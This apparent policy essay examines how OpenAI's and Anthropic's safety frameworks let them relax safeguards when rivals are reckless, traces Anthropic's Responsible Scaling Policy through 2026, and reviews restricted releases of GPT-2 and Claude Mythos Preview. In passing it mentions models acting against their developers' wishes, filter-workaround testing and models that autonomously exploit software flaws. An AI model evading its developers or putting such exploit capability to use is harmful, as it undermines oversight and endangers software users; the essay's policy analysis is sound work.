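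Google DeepMind's argument has a similar weakness. It supports an industry-wide rule but is a poor guide for a company acting without one, because if every developer waits until safeguards are adopted widely enough to be effective, nobody adopts them first. OpenAI now also accepts the need for common rules. On 30 November 2026, it proposed that all leading developers meet shared safety standards as their models become more capable, which would make it harder for any of them to cite a careless rival.

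These arguments for loosening also apply mainly to misuse, where a criminal refused by one company can go to another. They are weak for accidents and for models that act against their developer's wishes, because a second company's dangerous model adds to the risk from the first. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these cases. It covers weapons as well as AI that speeds up AI research, so OpenAI could in principle cite a rival's poor control of such AI as a reason to relax its own controls.

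### Has OpenAI used the clause?

No public record shows OpenAI using the clause since April 2025. That is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, because its policy commits it to announcing any adjustment. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance with the framework includes several complaints, but none about use of this clause. The company's most visible changes have been toward more caution. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced tighter security and monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, along with a pause in some of its training.

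There is less reason for confidence about the advisory group's reviews of baseline risk, since OpenAI doesn't have to announce when a rival's model affects one. It has compared its models with rivals' before a release at least once. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They found that the copy might add slightly to the biological capabilities of models already available for download, but not substantially. They wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Even the altered copy performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. OpenAI therefore didn't need the clause, but it still considered rivals' releases when deciding whether to release its own model.

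## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in September 2023 as a promise to stop training models that the company couldn't make safe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote that let it relax the policy if another developer was reckless, an exception it adopted before OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise because it expected rivals to continue if it stopped.

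### The promise to pause

Anthropic modeled the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in version 1.0 on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and it put its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Each level had its own safeguards against theft and misuse.

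Anthropic would test for the next level at least every three months, and sooner if the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. If a model reached ASL-3 before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until they were.

When Anthropic (2026) introduced the rewritten policy, it said it had originally hoped that making safeguards a condition of launching a model would lead its staff to build them faster. It had also hoped the policy would encourage other developers to adopt similar ones, which might later become industry standards or laws. Anthropic had recognised that it probably couldn't meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time its models reached those levels. The promise to pause therefore relied on predictions about both governments and rivals.

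That is a recollection from two and a half years later, but what Anthropic wrote at the time supports the part about rivals. When it announced the policy in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that adoption across the leading developers might create a "race to the top". It gave no probability or deadline, but anyone can check whether rivals published similar policies and whether those policies included a promise to stop.

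### What rivals copied

| Developer | First framework | What it promised if safeguards fell short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Pause training or delay release |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No release above "medium" risk, and no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Put development or release on hold, or take extra precautions |
| Meta | February 2025 | Stop development at the highest risk level, and withhold release at the next |
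| Microsoft | February 2025 | Pause development and release |
| Amazon | February 2025 | No release |

Anthropic's prediction about its rivals largely held, judging by their written policies. They copied the layout of Anthropic's policy, and most also promised to stop developing a model in some circumstances, although the circumstances varied and each company chose its own thresholds.

It is less clear that Anthropic caused this. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months. The evaluator now called METR had helped develop the idea and was recommending it to the whole industry in September 2023. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. In October, OpenAI announced a team to work on its own framework, so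 it may have started work before it saw Anthropic's.

Governments also set the next deadline, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a further summit in Paris the following February. The 16 included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just in time for the summit. Anthropic had expected pressure to come from recruits, customers and the press, but the dates suggest these three companies were responding to governments.

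The Seoul text adopted all the main parts of Anthropic's policy. Companies would set risk thresholds, describe safeguards and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model "at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The text made no exception for competitors' actions.

Later laws required much less than Anthropic had originally promised. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish a framework and follow it, but it lets them set the thresholds and doesn't require anyone to pause. New York's legislature voted in June 2025 to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that became law left out the ban. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to Anthropic's promise. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though they write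 their own criteria.

A company can easily make a written promise that it doesn't yet have to keep, and no developer is known to have paused training under its framework before 2026. Safeguards that slow a product or annoy customers are better evidence that rivals copied Anthropic. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with biological weapons. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with its strongest biological safeguards. Anthropic cites such filters as part of its influence on the industry. But OpenAI may have added its safeguards because it reached the same level of capability at about the same time, and its own framework also called for stronger protection at that point.

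### From rogue states to careless competitors

Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an emergency, but only in consultation with governments. The exception applied if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor that tested its models badly would not have qualified.

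Version 2.0 (October 2024) widened the exception. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It dropped its promise to consult a government first, and it didn't say how it would determine what the rival had done.

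The exception stayed in a footnote, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with what looked like an unconditional promise.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the later rewrite in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had "always had language" warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't hold to similar ones, though he accepted that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. He is right about the versions from October 2024 onwards, but "always" overstates the case for version 1.0, whose exception required an imminent catastrophe.

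Rivals seem to have copied the exception that loosened Anthropic's promises, as well as the promises themselves. Google DeepMind's warning of February 2025 and OpenAI's stricter clause of that April both came after Anthropic's footnote. But the companies could have arrived at these clauses independently, because they all faced the same problem.

Anthropic also loosened its policy in two places where it gave reasons unrelated to rivals. In version 2.1 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, saying the commitment added unnecessary complexity. In version 2.2 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, eight days before it put that standard into use, arguing that the dangers at ASL-3 didn't warrant protection against such people. Competition may have influenced the timing of either change, but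 Anthropic didn't mention it.

### Version 3.0 drops the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The plans and recommendations differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI be able to make a strong argument that even the most capable states couldn't steal it or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans, which it could carry out in full without meeting this standard, are ambitious research into better security, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and regular progress reports.

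Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective-action problem. It wrote that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that pausing alone would let careless developers set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Both statements remained unchanged in version 3.4 that July.

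Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Anthropic gave three other reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
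- Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- Some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by setting easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

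### Had rivals behaved recklessly, or did Anthropic expect them to?

By February 2026, Anthropic had seen that its tests were inconclusive, federal regulation had stalled, and several competitors were training models about as capable as its own. A pause would therefore have set the company back, and nobody was about to impose one on all developers.

The central claim, that rivals would keep developing AI without strong safeguards if Anthropic paused, was an untested prediction, because Anthropic had never paused. Anthropic reported that rivals had copied its framework and some of its filters. This supports a more optimistic forecast, but only for measures that barely reduce a company's lead. Rivals could well copy a filter and still exploit a pause, so the race to the top and the collective-action problem can both be real.

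The prediction was also convenient for Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold wouldn't have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had most of the safeguards it required, but crossing the next ones might have. Anthropic had also raised $30 billion twelve days before the rewrite, and investors rarely welcome a promise to pause development. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it admitted the problem hadn't arisen, when it could have pointed to a competitor's lapses and claimed that it had.

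One argument for acting early was that a company that rewrites its policy only when a pause is due will look as though it is breaking its word, and may decide badly under pressure. But the footnote already contained an exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and used the exception when there was evidence that it applied.

The changes in version 3.0 matter most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it no longer has to pause in that case. Under version 2.2, it had to pause unless it found that another developer was being reckless. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it finds that its rivals are either well behind or demonstrably careful.

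### The commitments that depend on competitors

Those findings about rivals matter because of Appendix A, which contains three conditional commitments. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs about rivals | What it must then do | Required delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
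| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | As long as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | As long as needed to catch up with them |
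| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it | None |

Anthropic applies its general rules to these commitments and names no separate judge. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Anthropic also pays outside reviewers to check about once a year whether it followed its procedures, but they don't judge whether its decisions were right.

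**Anthropic leads.** Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January and has clear evidence that its nearest rival is nine months behind. Anthropic needs five months to build a strong argument that the model is safe. The first commitment applies, so it delays. If the rival keeps working at the same speed, the lead shrinks by one month for every month of delay.

How long Anthropic must wait depends on what counts as a "significant" lead, which it hasn't defined. The longest required delay is the original lead minus the minimum that counts as significant. With a nine-month lead, the commitment would last six months if the minimum is three, long enough to finish the safety work, but only three months if the minimum is six, leaving the work incomplete. Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart implies that the required delay will usually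 be short or zero.

The commitment also applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close. If Anthropic thinks there is a 70% chance that no rival is close, it probably doesn't have clear evidence, so it has no duty to delay. A rival that keeps its strongest models in-house makes this evidence harder to get, and so makes it less likely that Anthropic has to delay.

**Anthropic doesn't lead.** Suppose two rivals already have highly capable models and Anthropic is about to finish its own. One rival has published a convincing argument that its model is safe and let outsiders check it, while the other has published nothing. The second commitment doesn't apply, because it requires strong evidence about every such competitor. Anthropic may go ahead, although it should try to adopt the first rival's better safeguards where they cost no more. If the other rival then produces a convincing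 argument too, Anthropic must match both before continuing.

One careless or secretive developer is enough to cancel this commitment. If the commitment depends on five rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of proving itself careful, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

The second commitment is close to a promise to wait as long as rivals do. It gives careful rivals an extra reason to publish their safety work, because together they can oblige Anthropic to match them. But if every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to go first.

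Anthropic's rivals are likely to be close behind it or ahead, and at least one is likely to have unclear safeguards. Appendix A doesn't require a delay in that situation. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but outsiders can't enforce that statement of intent. Anthropic made its freedom to pause in such cases explicit in version 3.1, after readers found the original wording unclear.

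If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must meet disclosure requirements, which it can do without slowing down. In a Risk Report, a public assessment it issues every three to six months, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

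### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The threshold behind Appendix A proved hard to define. In version 3.0, it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate at which AI improves, not researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic addressed a debated case by specifying that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, so that the overall pace of progress stays level.

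The current definition requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, and that automated research be a plausible cause of much of it. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold. Because gains compound, doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, models improve by a factor of 9 in effective scale in a normal year, and by a factor of 81 in a year at double the rate.

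By the summer, the acceleration was very close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put it at less than double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. If the normal gain over a period were ninefold, that factor would make it about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for an exact doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by then.

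On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in an amendment to its share-sale documents, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. The previous day it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Anthropic did not date the acceleration or identify the future models in the filing.

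Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be true, but concern about rivals now limits both what the public can learn about the threshold and what Anthropic has promised to do on reaching it.

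No public statement suggests that either of the two commitments about highly capable models was triggered. The first would require Anthropic to be about to develop such a model and to have clear evidence that nobody else will soon do so, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of a close race. The second would require strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the delay as giving researchers time to develop new protections. Anthropic's policy allows such a delay whether or not Appendix A applies. The company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current.

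Anthropic's own plans do take effect once the threshold is reached, and the company had finished part of that work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months ahead of target, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such workarounds. The system covered only the filters for chemical and biological weapons.

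The same finding would have had much larger consequences under version 2.2. That version had a very similar threshold, also set at two years of progress in one year, and required at minimum enough security to stop states from stealing the model. Anthropic hasn't publicly claimed to have such security, so it would probably have had to stop training more capable models until it had that security, or announce that a rival's recklessness justified using the footnote. This is the clearest sign of what the February change did in practice, although Anthropic might have set the threshold differently if a pause had depended on it.

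### Criticism and Anthropic's replies

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the rewrite among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, because it dropped the unilateral commitment to slow or stop when the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote a long reply defending the new policy as necessary for flexibility and arguing that Anthropic's example influences rivals far more when the company is at the frontier.

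Amodei pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that these included holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. Such decisions are better evidence of good intentions than a policy document. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic no choice. The decisions also don't address Calvin's point, because a company that has made sacrifices voluntarily may decide differently next time, and a unilateral commitment was meant to settle the matter in advance.

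Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft of version 3.0 and told TIME that it showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment raises an alarm. A partial answer is that Anthropic's thresholds hadn't raised a clear alarm either, and had instead produced long periods of doubt. Still, a company that has attached a pause to a fixed threshold must decide what to do about its doubts, and under the old rules Anthropic had resolved them by adding safeguards.

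Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company wouldn't follow. They also valued the new reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

That was also a prediction about rivals, and so far there is little sign that it has come true. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI is known to have added an exception for rivals to its framework since February 2026. But both had already made some allowance for rivals, so they had less reason to copy Anthropic's new version.

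Developers may have followed Anthropic in writing a separate framework for legal compliance. Calvin also complained that Anthropic was the first company to do this, and that its compliance framework was weaker than its original one, with no binding rules on models it uses only in-house. OpenAI published its own compliance framework in May 2026. California's law gave both companies a reason to produce such a document, so the resemblance doesn't prove copying. The law does give them a reason to put their more demanding promises outside the compliance framework, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a fine.

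## Models held back until rivals caught up: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model lapses once a rival is about to have one, so the company has to estimate how soon that will be. A developer that withholds a finished model needs the same estimate. OpenAI faced this question in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and Anthropic faced it in April 2026, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, to selected organisations. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

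### What holding a model back can buy

Holding back a model that is good at finding security flaws gives defenders a head start on fixing them, but only until criminals can get an equally good model elsewhere. How soon that happens depends partly on how a rival releases its model. If the rival also restricts access, defenders keep most of their head start. Selling access to everyone, with filters against misuse, shortens it, although criminals still have to get around the filters and risk losing their accounts. The head start ends for good once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between closed and open-weight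 models as preparation time for defenders.

Overestimating how long attackers will take to catch up does more harm than underestimating it. If defenders spread their repairs evenly over 18 months and attackers catch up after seven, only 39% of the repairs will be done. Planning for six months when attackers take twelve only makes defenders hurry more than they needed to.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible news or fiction. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It first released smaller versions, which had fewer parameters (the values a model learns in training).

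| Release date in 2019 | Parameters | Weeks since the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | 0 |
| Early May | 355 million | 11 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 27 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | 38 |

In February, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers "have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results", but it published no estimate of how long others would need to copy the full GPT-2 model. It argued that its release strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. It also said it would publicly discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it listed what it would consider before releasing larger versions, including evidence of misuse and the likelihood and timing of replication.

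By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-sized copy, though doing so could have made OpenAI's six months of restraint pointless. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would publish his, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. The Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Hugging Face adopted staged releases of their own.

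On 22 August 2019, 27 weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of it. They had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, and they trained the copy with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They argued that others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger language model of its own.

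OpenAI reviewed the whole process in a report completed in November. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and released the full model.

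Neither replication nor evidence of misuse seems to have determined when OpenAI released the larger GPT-2 models. It released the 774-million-parameter version at the six-month point it had named in February, two days before the Brown copy appeared. It then waited another eleven weeks to release the full model, although anyone could already download a comparable one, and explained that it was continuing with its original plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The groups it had spoken to may have made it more willing to release the August version. The misuse findings allowed the final release in November but did not set its date. If they had been alarming, withholding the model by then would have achieved little.

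Those last 11 weeks may have helped to establish a norm, but they gave defenders almost no protection. The first 27 weeks gave them some, though it is hard to say how much they needed, since OpenAI had found little misuse of the smaller versions.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic had better evidence of danger in 2026. Announcing the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the company said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model had also worked out how to exploit many of these flaws without human help. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe this ability to exploit flaws as a primary reason for the limited release. They were most concerned that the model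 could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at the start, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. Google and Amazon, both partners, develop competing models, so some rivals could use Mythos Preview from the first day. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that OpenAI was conspicuously absent.

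Anthropic kept the first Claude in-house in 2022 without telling the public, but Mythos came with an announcement and several forecasts of when rivals would match it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave the most definite one. He expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Six days later, Clark told a conference that Mythos was "not a special model". Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quotes him as expecting other companies to have equivalents in "a few months", with Chinese open-weight ones "a year to a year and a half later".

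In May, Amodei estimated that companies had six to twelve months to fix their software before Chinese models caught up, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, predicted that "many other AI companies" would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

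Anthropic wanted software companies to act and governments to regulate, so it had a reason to stress urgency and predict that rivals would catch up soon. It had little to gain from the longer forecasts, which turned out to be the least accurate.

Anthropic may have given up less revenue by restricting the model than it appears. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Partners would also pay for the model once their free usage ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

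### How long OpenAI took

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which it released later in April. AISI tested both models on a simulated attack against a company's network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in Mythos Preview's favour almost one time in five. But Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed that one.

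*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains why many people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Testers had first used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a stronger one. Several tests were also too easy to show a difference between them. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them on exploiting flaws, and found that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

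If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of that trend, it would match Mythos Preview in August, about four months after GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because Epoch's 90% ranges run from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. The next outside test is consistent with the estimate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models available to the public had completed the network attack by 12 August. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, as often as Mythos Preview or slightly more. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, didn't name the four models, so one of the best two could be Anthropic's own.

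OpenAI had very probably caught up with Mythos Preview by November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 61% for OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on a test of complete attacks. Epoch reports that Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on an earlier version. The test now uses different tasks for each company, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

No known outside evaluation shows when Google first had a comparable model. Anthropic's comparison shows Gemini 4 Carbon close to Claude on several programming tests but gives no cyber scores for it.

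### How long open-weight developers took

Open-weight models were well behind in the summer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed AISI's network attack test once in ten attempts. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, which the best models did about half the time.

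Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June as the successor to Mythos Preview, and Epoch judged it to be modestly better. Kimi K3.1 Pro has therefore probably caught up with Mythos Preview too, at least at attacks of this kind. Moonshot released the model in October and published the weights in November, seven to eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

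| Forecast | Period it implies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graham, 7 April: other companies release similar models in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | Probably too slow, as GPT-5.5 came close in April and OpenAI may have caught up by August |
| Clark, 13 April: other companies have similar systems in a few months | Summer 2026 | About right |
| Clark, 13 April: Chinese open-weight models follow 12 to 18 months later | April 2027 at the earliest | Too slow by about five months or more |
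| Amodei, 5 May: Chinese models catch up in 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 | About right, at the short end |
| Anthropic, 2 June: many other companies have such models in 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 | Too early to tell |

Two people outside Anthropic also predicted well when rivals would catch up. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed in April that open-weight models would take "something like six months" to catch up at finding flaws, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

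Simply adding the estimated lag to 7 April would have been more accurate than most of these forecasts. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, which gives 7 November, and Moonshot published its weights that month. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). AISI's July estimate for open-weight models, four to seven months, would have given August to November. AISI reasonably warned that such models might not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, but Moonshot soon did.

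Anthropic repeated "six months" in April, May and June, so the earliest date in its forecasts moved from October to November to December. The forecasts covered slightly different groups of rivals, so they don't contradict one another. But a defender who heard only the June forecast would have thought there was more time than the April forecast allowed.

### How rivals and sceptics responded

OpenAI used both restricted and open releases. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would offer it only to a small set of companies through Trusted Access for Cyber. That programme already existed, so OpenAI had the idea of restricting access before Anthropic's announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that other developers were also considering restricted releases so that defenders would get the models first. Sam Altman said that OpenAI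 was seeing "similar results to Anthropic", according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5.5 to the public that month, with safeguards. Epoch reports that sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed. That is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of releasing Mythos Preview, which was much better at exploiting flaws and would have reached the public without the safeguards Anthropic was still developing.

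Chinese developers mostly chose open release. In June, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, SC Media UK reports. It performed well below Mythos Preview, and AISI placed it level with closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. Moonshot then published Kimi K3, TechInformed confirms, although AISI and CAISI had found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Another Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, took advantage of the publicity by calling its own system "China's version of Mythos".

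Platformer noted a common complaint that developers' warnings about their own models can work as marketing. Some security researchers objected more specifically that AI could already find many software flaws. One person with early access to Mythos Preview said AI had been finding more bugs than researchers could handle "for months if not years", according to The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). The Decoder reports that the security company AISLE gave other models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight models it tested caught one of the best-known.

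AISLE's test was easier than Anthropic's, because AISLE gave each model the relevant piece of code instead of making it search a whole program. Still, Epoch accepts that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. When rivals caught up therefore depends on the skill, and some may never have been far behind in finding flaws.

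### Wider access and what defenders achieved

Anthropic widened access in several steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said it expanded access partly because it expected rivals to have similar models soon, so the prospect of competition led it to give more defenders access earlier.

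Anthropic was more cautious about general release, writing on 2 June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. Within ten days it had released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use with safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas, and had given Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. The US government then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models from 12 June to 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

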